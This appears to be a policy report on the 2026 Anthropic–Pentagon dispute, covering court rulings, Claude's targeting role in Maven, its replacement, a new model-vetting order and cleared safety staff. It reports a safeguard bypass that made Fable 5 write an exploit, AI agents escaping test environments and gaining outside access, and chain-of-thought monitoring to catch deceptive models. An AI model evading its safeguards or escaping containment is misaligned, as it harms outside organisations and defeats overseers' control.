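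The weakness is that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts (sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data), so it more naturally means tampering with a product than designing one with known limits. The Pentagon could also more simply decline to install a version that refused too much. That would not protect it against a hidden restriction that its tests missed, but the past refusals are weak evidence of hidden restrictions because users noticed them at once.

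Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. This is almost certainly an error for "did not", because one of the majority's main grounds for upholding the exclusion was that Anthropic met the definition.

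### Why both rulings can stand

Lin and the D.C. Circuit reviewed separate decisions under separate laws, and neither court has to follow the other. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about § 3252, and he distinguished that law by its wording. Section 3252 covers an adversary who might subvert a military system, so a company outside its scope could still fall under the law before the D.C. Circuit, which covers a person who might manipulate a product.

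The courts contradict each other on free speech. Both accepted that the Constitution protected Anthropic's public statements, but Lin found that the statements had prompted the designation, while the majority found "no causal connection" between them and the § 4713 exclusion. The difference is partly because Lin also reviewed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which both went far beyond a dispute over a purchase. This does not explain everything, because both designations date from the same days and arose from the same dispute. The majority also gave more weight to the failed contract talks, while Lin gave more to what officials had said about the press.

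Lin's account of the motive is more persuasive because officials said at the time that Anthropic's public conduct was part of the reason. The D.C. Circuit's result could still be right if the Pentagon would have excluded Claude over the contract alone. The government had to prove in Lin's court that it would have done so, and failed.

Lin's ruling prevents agencies other than the Pentagon from enforcing Trump's ban, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Contracts that include the 2018 law's standard clauses may require a company to identify and report where it uses Claude in government work, and to stop using it if the Pentagon says so. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it unclear whether these requirements cover a contractor's general office work, such as drafting staff emails.

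### What the appeal ruling means for other labs

Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so under Katsas's interpretation any lab could count as a supply-chain risk. The lab's motive for blocking a request, whether political hostility or preventing a massacre, would not matter. The opinion cites Anthropic's refusal to help make biological weapons as an example of the company's restrictions. Katsas did not suggest that this safeguard was a threat, and the Pentagon is unlikely to want it removed. But under his interpretation, the only legal difference between this safeguard and an unwanted refusal is that the Pentagon does not object to the safeguard.

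OpenAI may be more exposed than Anthropic was to the accusation of manipulating a deployed model. It says it runs classifiers around its models on the Pentagon's classified networks and has full discretion over them, while Anthropic could not block any request to Claude Gov from outside. If an OpenAI classifier refused to let an air base's security office analyse Americans' location data, OpenAI could cite the surveillance clause in its contract. But if the Pentagon thought the contract allowed the analysis, it could argue, as it did about Anthropic, that OpenAI was manipulating how the model worked.

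Agreeing to all lawful uses therefore might not protect a lab. The two limits Anthropic fought over were contract clauses, but the majority relied heavily on restrictions trained into Claude, which would have remained even if the clauses had been removed. A lab could reduce the legal risk by removing such restrictions from its government models, or by letting the government adjust them, as Google has reportedly agreed to do. Either choice would weaken the only safeguard Anthropic could be sure of having on a closed network.

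The decision also gives labs a reason to publish less about their safeguards, because the government can quote what they publish in court. Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" and on Kaplan's and Amodei's descriptions of how its training works.

The court did not decide that every refusal justifies an exclusion. A secretary must still find that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would do. Anthropic's case also combined past refusals, a failed negotiation and a dispute over an actual operation. A lab on good terms with the Pentagon probably has little to fear for now. But the majority's deference gives the Pentagon a strong position in any disagreement, because the lab would have to challenge its exclusion in the same court after losing the department's business. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the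 reasoning might also apply to a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over an unpaid bill.

The ruling lets the Pentagon use a security law, rather than an ordinary purchasing decision, to make a lab choose between keeping its safeguards and keeping its place in Pentagon systems. This makes it harder for a lab to refuse to change its safeguards, but the ruling does not let the government retrain the lab's model or order the lab to do so.

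### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, repeating every argument the panel had rejected. The Trump administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects one here because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and he selected them because the court had stepped in. The dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling are better reasons to think the request has a chance. If the judges agree to rehear the case, they would normally set aside the panel's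 judgment when they do so. That would remove the legal support for the exclusion but would not automatically end it.

The government's appeal of Lin's March order is also on hold. Both sides asked the appeals court in San Francisco to wait for the ruling in Washington. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's August decision too.

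## 2026: Claude in military operations and its replacement

The US military kept using Claude in its campaign against Iran while Anthropic and the government argued in court. The campaign began within days of Trump's order of 27 February. Emil Michael said the Pentagon was then relying on a single AI model for its classified work. Replacing it took more than six months.

### What Claude did inside Maven

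The best-documented military use of Claude was in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and targeting platform, which grew out of the Project Maven work that Google employees had protested. Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intelligence reports and displays them on a shared map. Image-recognition software, a different kind of AI from a chatbot, marks objects that might be vehicles or missile launchers.

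In a system like this, a user types a question, and Palantir's software finds the relevant records, adds instructions and sends everything to a language model. The model returns text, such as a summary or a ranked list. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* relays a *Washington Post* account, based on unnamed sources, that Claude worked on classified data inside Maven and helped with targeting and with prioritizing targets.

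Suppose an intelligence officer wants to know which of 60 suspected missile launchers to examine first. The software collects each site's coordinates, sighting times and any reports that mention it. The model might list ten sites in order of priority, with a reason for each, such as that a launcher moved overnight. The officer checks the images and passes the best candidates to targeting staff, who estimate the civilian harm and choose a weapon. A military lawyer reviews the plan, and a commander approves or rejects it.

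In this example an officer decides whether to fire, but the model influences what the officer sees. The launcher it ranked eleventh may get no attention that day. If the model invented the overnight move, the officer will find out only by checking the original record, which is easy to do for three suggestions an hour but impossible for a hundred. The public accounts of the Iran campaign do not establish where in the process people checked Claude's suggestions, how long they had or how many they rejected, so the human review could have been careful or a formality.

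Either way, this use probably crossed neither of the two limits Anthropic was defending, because ranking targets for a commander leaves a person in the loop.

### The evidence from the Iran war

The strongest evidence that Anthropic products were used in US operations in Iran comes from a named official. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that on 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, discussed how long it would take to start moving away from the products in use there. The mention of Iran is Bloomberg's paraphrase, not a direct quotation, but Stanley was the official responsible for the systems. An Associated Press story, published by WTOP as *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026), also reported that Claude was part of classified systems used in the war.

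The more detailed accounts, including the *Post*'s reporting on targeting, depend on anonymous sources. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) recounts that sources told CBS News the military used Claude in operations connected with the conflict after Trump's order. These reports and Stanley's remarks agree that the military used Claude, but only the anonymous accounts describe what Claude did. None of them shows how much it affected the choice of targets or how often it was wrong.

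Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, and Hegseth gave Anthropic the same period to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon could therefore use Claude in March without disobeying the president, so the headline "despite federal ban" is misleading.

### Why removal was slow

Stanley expected the transition to take more than a month just to begin. The Pentagon first had to get other models onto the classified networks. OpenAI had signed its classified agreement only on 27 February, and Google signed its own two months later. Staff then had to install and test each model on those networks, as they had with Claude.

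Software built around one model also has to be adjusted to work with another. Instructions that get a usable list of sites from Claude may lead a different model to leave out the coordinates or refuse to answer. Engineers have to rewrite the instructions in every tool that uses the model and compare the new answers with the old ones. Vincent describes Claude as deeply intertwined with the systems of the military and its major vendors. On 8 June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

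Organizations with less to change moved faster. Capital Brief reported that within days of the February order, ten defence start-ups backed by the investor J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work or were cutting back and looking for a substitute. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that on 20 March Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps said the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, citing new department guidance. Stanley had spoken about Claude's use in Iran three days earlier, so evidently not every part of the military stopped using it at once.

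Michael gave the first figure for the whole move on 10 September, when he told reporters that "about 90%" had transitioned and that the department would finish by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven and with Palantir had moved "months ago". He did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or something else, and nobody outside the department has checked it. If Hegseth's six months ran from his post of 27 February, the department had already missed the deadline by two weeks.

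Some time after the D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September, a spokesperson said the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Michael had announced the end-of-month target two weeks before the ruling, so the ruling cannot have caused the move, although the headline links the two.

Michael was less categorical on 20 November, when CNBC asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of a ZeroHedge article, he ruled out "war activities", supply-chain work and the things Anthropic refuses to do. That does not exclude other uses, such as office work or research. He may have been thinking of Mythos, Anthropic's cyber-focused model, which he had described in May as a separate matter that the whole government was handling. Or he may just have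 been speaking loosely. The spokesperson's statement is clearer, but it is a single sentence with no supporting detail.

### Who had the leverage?

Michael has described a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realized how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing access might mean. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that this realization ultimately led to the break. The Pentagon's dependence on one supplier gave Anthropic bargaining power. The military had accepted the company's limits from the start, and Michael was still exchanging drafts with Amodei after Hegseth had signed the designation.

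Anthropic's power was limited because it could not switch off the installed copies. It could withhold only support and new versions, and Amodei had instead offered to help with a handover. Anthropic's position gained time, but the company did not get the terms it wanted.

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude also gave it a reason to find alternatives. In the podcast interview that WTOP reported, Michael said he wanted a "reliable, steady partner" for autonomous systems, someone who would not "wig out in the middle". In September he said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the lead among AI companies changes every month and the chosen model might fall behind. By that reasoning, the Pentagon would have added vendors eventually even if Anthropic had accepted all its terms. The dispute probably made it act sooner.

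Michael's phrase "solely reliant" needs some qualification. Microsoft had installed GPT-4 in a top-secret cloud in 2024, and Toh and Mullins list models from both Anthropic and OpenAI among Maven's tools. He may have meant that Claude did nearly all the work that mattered in operations, which would create the same dependence even if another model was installed on a nearby network.

With several vendors in place, the Pentagon can give a lab's work to a competitor whose model is already installed and tested, perhaps within days. This has one advantage for the labs, since a company could withdraw on principle without depriving troops of a tool in the middle of an operation. But withdrawing would not prevent the use it objected to.

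Michael has also argued that the replacements are better, telling reporters that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael led the removal of Claude and was relaying other people's opinions, which compared newer versions of ChatGPT with a Claude that the department had little reason to update after March. He offered no figures on accuracy, and a faster model helps a targeting cell only if people still have time to check its output.

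The Pentagon replaced Claude but kept Palantir's Maven platform, which controls what records reach a model and how users see the answers. The department can now replace language models more easily than it can replace Palantir, so some of the dependence that worried Michael remains, but on a different company.

### Did a use limit ever stop a military use?

No public evidence shows that a lab's use limit ever stopped a military operation or made the Pentagon abandon a particular use. The Pentagon had good reason to publicize such a case in court and on television, but the examples it has given are contract wording or hypothetical attacks. A dramatic unreported case is therefore unlikely, although secrecy could hide one.

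Michael's favourite example is missile defence. In March he described having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, a scenario involving Golden Dome, Trump's planned system for intercepting missiles from space. He also asked who could object to a laser that automatically shoots down drones above a base full of sleeping soldiers. Both are fair objections to a badly written ban on autonomous weapons, but Golden Dome was still a future programme, so Anthropic's terms could not have prevented it from intercepting a missile. Anthropic replied by citing an earlier statement by Amodei that the company had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit the use of its technology in an ad hoc way.

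Michael has also complained about older wording. According to NDTV Profit's *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'*, he said on the Ruthless podcast that the contract he read after six months in the job barred the use of AI for "battlefield management". He repeated this on CNBC in November and added weapons development. If the contract did contain that clause and it was still in force in March, ranking targets in Iran looks very much like something it prohibited. The clause, if it existed, did not keep Claude out of Maven. The parties may have relaxed it by March or given "battlefield management" a narrower meaning, or the military may have ignored it, which Anthropic would have had no way to notice. The public record is consistent with each possibility.

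His November description also leaves out the concessions Anthropic made during the talks. After those concessions, Anthropic was defending only the two limits, and battlefield management is a much wider category than either.

A contract limit can work without anyone reporting it. For example, a military lawyer might read the terms and advise a unit against an action. The refusals the CDC encountered came from Claude's training, so they are not evidence that a contract clause restrained anyone. The clearest effect of the two limits was on Anthropic, which lost the Pentagon's business for insisting on them.

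### Civilian agencies buy more Claude

Outside the Pentagon, use of Claude has grown. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) arranged for all three branches of government to get Claude for $1 (GSA 2025). The agency suspended Claude on its own AI platform after Trump's order. Lin then blocked the order.

On 27 October 2026 Anthropic and the GSA expanded the arrangement. According to Business Today, government bodies get a 40% discount on usage, with no minimum purchase. The offer covers Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and direct access for software developers. It is open to federal agencies, Congress, the courts, and state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Agencies can also use Claude in environments authorized for sensitive but unclassified work. The old offer, at $1 per user, was due to expire four days later, so some agencies may pay more than before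 despite the discount.

Anthropic says that around 500 federal, state and local organizations use Claude, that weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February, and that usage in federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. Nobody has independently verified these figures, and usage could still be low after a twentyfold increase if it started from a small base. Anthropic also cites a four-week pilot in Utah in which about 24 of 34 software developers (71%) reported saving at least 20 hours.

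In September the GSA had announced a 50% discount on ChatGPT for federal agencies, lasting 27 months from 1 October. Anthropic got a similar kind of agreement despite the designation, which suggests that the agency was treating it as an ordinary supplier, without favouring it.

The administration has not been united on excluding Anthropic. In early September Michael publicly reaffirmed the exclusion despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described officials as "not entirely aligned" on the company. Later that month Trump hosted Amodei for dinner at the White House.

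The two policies are easier to reconcile if the designation concerns Anthropic's terms and not the safety of its software. Michael said almost exactly this on CNBC, where he called the company a risk because its terms of service rule out things the Pentagon needs, such as weapons development. If he had still believed, as he wrote in March, that Claude might contain backdoors, its spread through civilian agencies and the courts should have alarmed him too.

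The lost defence work did not visibly hurt Anthropic's value. The company listed its shares on the Nasdaq at a valuation of almost $2 trillion the day before Michael's interview. But its contractors and customers still have to separate defence work from other work. A software company that works for both the Pentagon and NASA may have to keep Claude out of its Pentagon project while using it freely on the NASA one.

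## April to November 2026: government involvement in testing and releasing new models

In spring 2026, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its systems, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that other officials wanted. It was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which could help attackers break into computers or help defenders repair the flaws first. Its release set off a "new cybersecurity panic", according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Until then, the government's dispute with the labs had mostly concerned how its own staff used the models. Over the next few months, the government also gained influence over when labs released new models and to whom.

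### Officials seek Mythos

On 19 May, government lawyers defended Anthropic's exclusion in the D.C. Circuit while other officials were working out how to use Mythos against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had kept working with Anthropic after March. This shows that the Pentagon was not united, though it does not establish that the NSA had Mythos.

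Anthropic was also helping to shape policy. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) says the company had spent ten weeks working with the government on the approach behind Trump's June order on AI security. It lists the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and unnamed national-security agencies. The work therefore began in about late April, between the first court rulings and the May hearing.

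Officials could want Mythos without reopening the argument over use limits, since repairing software involves neither surveillance nor autonomous weapons.

### Executive Order 14409

By early May the administration was considering mandatory vetting of new models, Tom's Hardware reported. Under a separate plan, the Pentagon would have led safety testing of AI for federal, state and local governments. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders reportedly called him (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*.

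On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a lab could ask whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model", meaning its hacking abilities pass a threshold. The lab could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

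The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", though they are usually described as a period before public launch. That release may come well before the launch, in which case the government would see the model first, selected companies next and the public last.

Two parts of the government test models. The order gives the main job to the NSA and only a small role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that began as Biden's AI Safety Institute.

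| | NSA | CAISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis for testing | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary agreements with individual developers |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Role under the order | Its director decides which models are covered | Officials must consult its parent agency |
| Results | Classified; shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Published some reports, but had stopped by August 2026 |

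CAISI's agreements, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes, are broader than the order. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release. It also gives nobody a right to sue, so a lab could not use the order to challenge the NSA's decision in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates substantial institutions.

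### What a lab learns from a classified test

Suppose the NSA gives a new model 50 programs with known flaws and counts how many the model can break into. Foreign governments might not have found some of these flaws, which would be a good reason to keep the test secret. If the lab gets the full results, it may see that the model is especially good at attacking, for example, the software that controls pumps and valves. It can then train a classifier to block such requests. If the lab learns only that its model is "covered", it knows that it should be careful, but not which kinds of attack to guard against.

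The phrase "as appropriate" allows either outcome. Even a full result would reach only lab employees with clearances, who may not be the people building the safeguards. No completed NSA assessment appears to have become public, so outsiders can't tell how much the labs learn.

Keeping the questions secret does make the test better, because a lab can't train a model on them as it could on the benchmark datasets offered in the 2025 contracts.

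### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied both inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company statement in The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, was running a script that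 sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script received its last reply just before 7 p.m. Pacific time, and its next attempt returned an error.

The government therefore caused the suspension, although Anthropic chose to apply it to Americans too. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic says the reason was a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says its own tests found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost no new capability.

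Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government had some reason to act before investigating. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, a bypass that defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public the abilities that Anthropic was keeping for a few partners. Officials could not have known within hours whether the Amazon technique was that serious. But a ban based on nationality was a poor remedy for a faulty safeguard, since an American criminal could have used the same technique.

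Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Pressure from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to make its public model refuse more, a few months after the Pentagon had pushed labs towards fewer refusals in military versions. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

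The government restricted Mythos 5 more tightly. Anthropic restored access for a set of US organizations only after the government approved it on 26 June, and was still coordinating with officials on which other partners could have the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). A bipartisan group of House members wrote on 18 June to demand the directive's legal justification, according to a commercial briefing by Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

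### The framework that the White House would not publish

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August it went through the text with staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, and told them it would not publish the framework. The Next Web reported that an official said being unclassified was no reason to broadcast something, which suggests that only the NSA's benchmarks are classified. The companies had commented on a draft, but Axios reported that officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so some are working partly from memory.

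What outsiders know of the contents comes from the order and from unnamed participants:

- The framework was expected to set the terms for government access to unreleased models, including confidentiality, protection against theft and insiders, and nondisclosure, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).
- It applies only to "closed" models, whose weights the developer keeps, according to an AFP story, The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*.
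- It has no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before their release.
- Its definition of a covered model is loose. One source told Axios that it amounts to telling companies "you know what I mean".

The NSA may have a precise threshold that it has not shown to the companies. Participants also told Axios that they did not know how to start the process or who would review their models.

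The missing incident process matters because in July OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic found that its own models had gained access to three organizations during tests. These failures happened before release, so a government review that begins 30 days before a model goes to partners may start too late to catch such failures.

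Exempting open models is also hard to justify on security grounds alone, because a lab can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but not an open one. The likely reason for the exemption is competition with China, whose developers publish strong open models and would not submit them to the NSA anyway.

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies outside the meeting may not volunteer for a review whose rules they cannot read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left and right that wants the text published. The firms also had a commercial interest in the talks. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that technology companies were proposing ideas that would keep federal contracts flowing. The framework was still unpublished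 on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### CAISI moves towards the White House

CAISI lost some of its independence over the same months. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help run it. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior staff would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. By then the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

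In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked staff at the US centre for AI safety to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his successor had resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer published its reports on models.

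Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others expect the centre to get more attention and money by being closer to the president. The centre's $10 million is a strong argument for the second view, but more money would not make up for the missing reports.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House accord of 29 September gives the government no power to enforce it. Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, and bring in outside auditors, with oversight by their boards. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that such promises can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. That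 could matter in a lawsuit against a careless lab, but a court would decide the outcome.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* pointed out that nothing released at the time gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. After its first meeting, Clayton said it had set out "a protocol and path" for making sure the companies implement the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). He did not say what would happen to a company that failed to implement it.

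The Force's main task is to advise Trump in a report due within 120 days. Under its charter, it will reportedly consider whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement would give the government a new power and address the July incidents better than the August framework does. Emil Michael, one of the Force's three vice chairs, wrote the memo behind Anthropic's designation and is helping to write recommendations for all the labs while in open conflict with Anthropic.

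### Does safety gain from the secrecy?

The best argument for these arrangements is that the government learns about new models early. Semafor's opinion column *View* argues that early access gives the state a head start on cyber offence and defence, and that the state would want to keep this private anyway. The NSA knows far more than any lab about how foreign governments break into computers. If it shares even part of that knowledge, the labs can build better safeguards. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to send officials its threat reports before publishing them, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for government tests.

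The same column concedes that secret approval inspires little confidence and that nobody accepts it for medicines or cars. The comparison with cars helps distinguish the tests from the rules. An agency may have to keep the flaws in its 50 test programs secret, but it can still disclose which kinds of model it reviews, whether it has reviewed a particular model, and whether it asked for changes.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It both defends American computer networks and attacks foreign ones, so it may want to use the abilities it is supposed to assess as dangers. CAISI, a civilian body that used to publish, did not have this conflict.

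The only well-documented case, Fable 5, supports the critics more than the government. The warning came from a company's researchers, and the public explanation came mainly from Anthropic. Without Anthropic's post, other labs would have had little idea which weakness led to the directive or how to avoid one themselves. Government involvement has plausibly added expertise on cyberattacks, but outsiders cannot measure how much. The public is certainly getting less information, because the framework is unpublished and CAISSI's reports have stopped.

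### Who decides on release?

On paper, the labs still decide whether to release their models. They choose whether to submit a model, and the government's 30-day period does not end in approval or rejection. But the order rules out mandatory approval only under its own section on frontier models. It does not limit export-control law, which the Commerce Department used ten days after the order to remove a model from the market in one evening.

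The review is voluntary, but a lab that skips it knows that officials who have not seen the model can still stop it, and that an early look might reassure them. There is no evidence that anyone threatened to stop a model in order to get early access. Anthropic promised wider early access in the same post that announced the end of the controls, but did not describe the promise as a condition for ending them.

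The decision on Mythos 5 was shared more openly, since the government approved the group of organizations that regained access. By this report's definition of partial nationalization, June 2026 is the clearest case of the state controlling a lab's release decisions, although that control lasted less than three weeks and affected one company. Anthropic asked for regulation that would apply equally to every frontier developer, with a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases.

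## 2024 to 2026: safety staff inside and outside classified work

Once a model runs on a closed network, people with clearances have to read the alerts, retest new versions and object when something goes wrong. The labs have said very little about who these people are. Objectors outside the classified work have been much more visible, especially at Google.

### Who is on the inside

OpenAI has made the most explicit promise, to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop" on its Pentagon work. It gave this as one reason why the military could not use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But OpenAI did not say how many researchers would be involved, whether they would see users' requests or only test results, or whether any of them could halt a use. The company's managers decide whether to change the safeguards or end the contract, so a worried researcher would have to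 persuade them.

OpenAI's job postings give some idea of the cleared people it wants. The *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* posting asks for an active Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. The engineer works alongside defence and intelligence customers, builds systems for them quickly, and should "spot risks early" and "adjust without slowing down". The *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* is closer to safety work, since the lead manages the company's part in government testing and classified benchmarks. However, the job is in the policy department, and OpenAI's technical teams will often run the tests.

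A third posting, OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*, does include the authority to stop work, but only work that would break security rules. For example, this manager could stop an engineer from taking a phone into a secure room, but could not halt work because a model was ranking targets badly.

None of the three jobs is for a safety researcher, but OpenAI may have put researchers it already employed through vetting, which it would not need to advertise. Job postings also can't establish who works at a company, only which roles it wants to fill.

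The evidence about Anthropic is firmer but covers a different question. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of its public-sector business, said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic staff go through government clearance vetting. He added that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company whose cleared staff had done development work, according to AIChief, a news site that summarized the filing. He also testified in the case that Anthropic cannot see what military users type. Cleared employees therefore helped make the model but do not appear to monitor how the Pentagon uses it.

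| Lab | What is public about cleared staff | Kind of evidence | Power to halt a military use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Engineers, with safety and alignment researchers "in the loop" | Company promise; job postings for other roles | Company says it controls its safeguards; none stated for researchers |
| Anthropic | Cleared staff worked on developing models | Sworn declaration | None over an installed model |
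| Google | No comparable promise | Press report of contract terms | Reportedly no veto |
| xAI | On-site engineers, with no stated safety role | Company's 2025 product launch | Not public |

Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google's AI lab, DeepMind, over the Pentagon deal, was worried by the lack of safety staff on Google's side. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) argues that any credible case for the safety of an advanced Google model would depend heavily on monitoring its "chain of thought", the notes a model writes while it works through a problem. These notes are imperfect, but reading them is one of the best ways to catch a model that is deceiving its users. Someone trained has to read them or check what an automated monitor flags. Google's staff cannot do this on a classified network, and Turner expects that by default the military will have nobody trained to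 do it.

He is guessing about the installation, since Google has not described it. The military could also train its own people or run an automated monitor, as it already does with the risk scores on Claude Gov. But he identifies a way a classified deployment could undermine a lab's safety framework without anyone changing the framework or the model.

### What a clearance changes

A researcher can get a clearance only if an employer with classified work sponsors the application and the government approves it. For the most sensitive programmes, the government approves people separately for each programme. OpenAI's security posting mentions the main steps, which are a briefing on the programme's secrets and rules (called "indoctrination"), a polygraph test if the customer requires one, and a debriefing at the end.

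The government can also withdraw access, and courts have generally refused to review the merits of clearance decisions since the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. A safety researcher who annoys the government customer therefore risks losing the access the job requires, and the lab could do little about it. No such case at an AI lab appears to have become public, but the possibility may make people careful about what they say.

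People with access to compartmented intelligence also promise to submit relevant writing for government review before they show it to anyone without clearance. The Supreme Court enforced such a promise in 1980, when it let the government take the earnings from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without review. The government had conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information.

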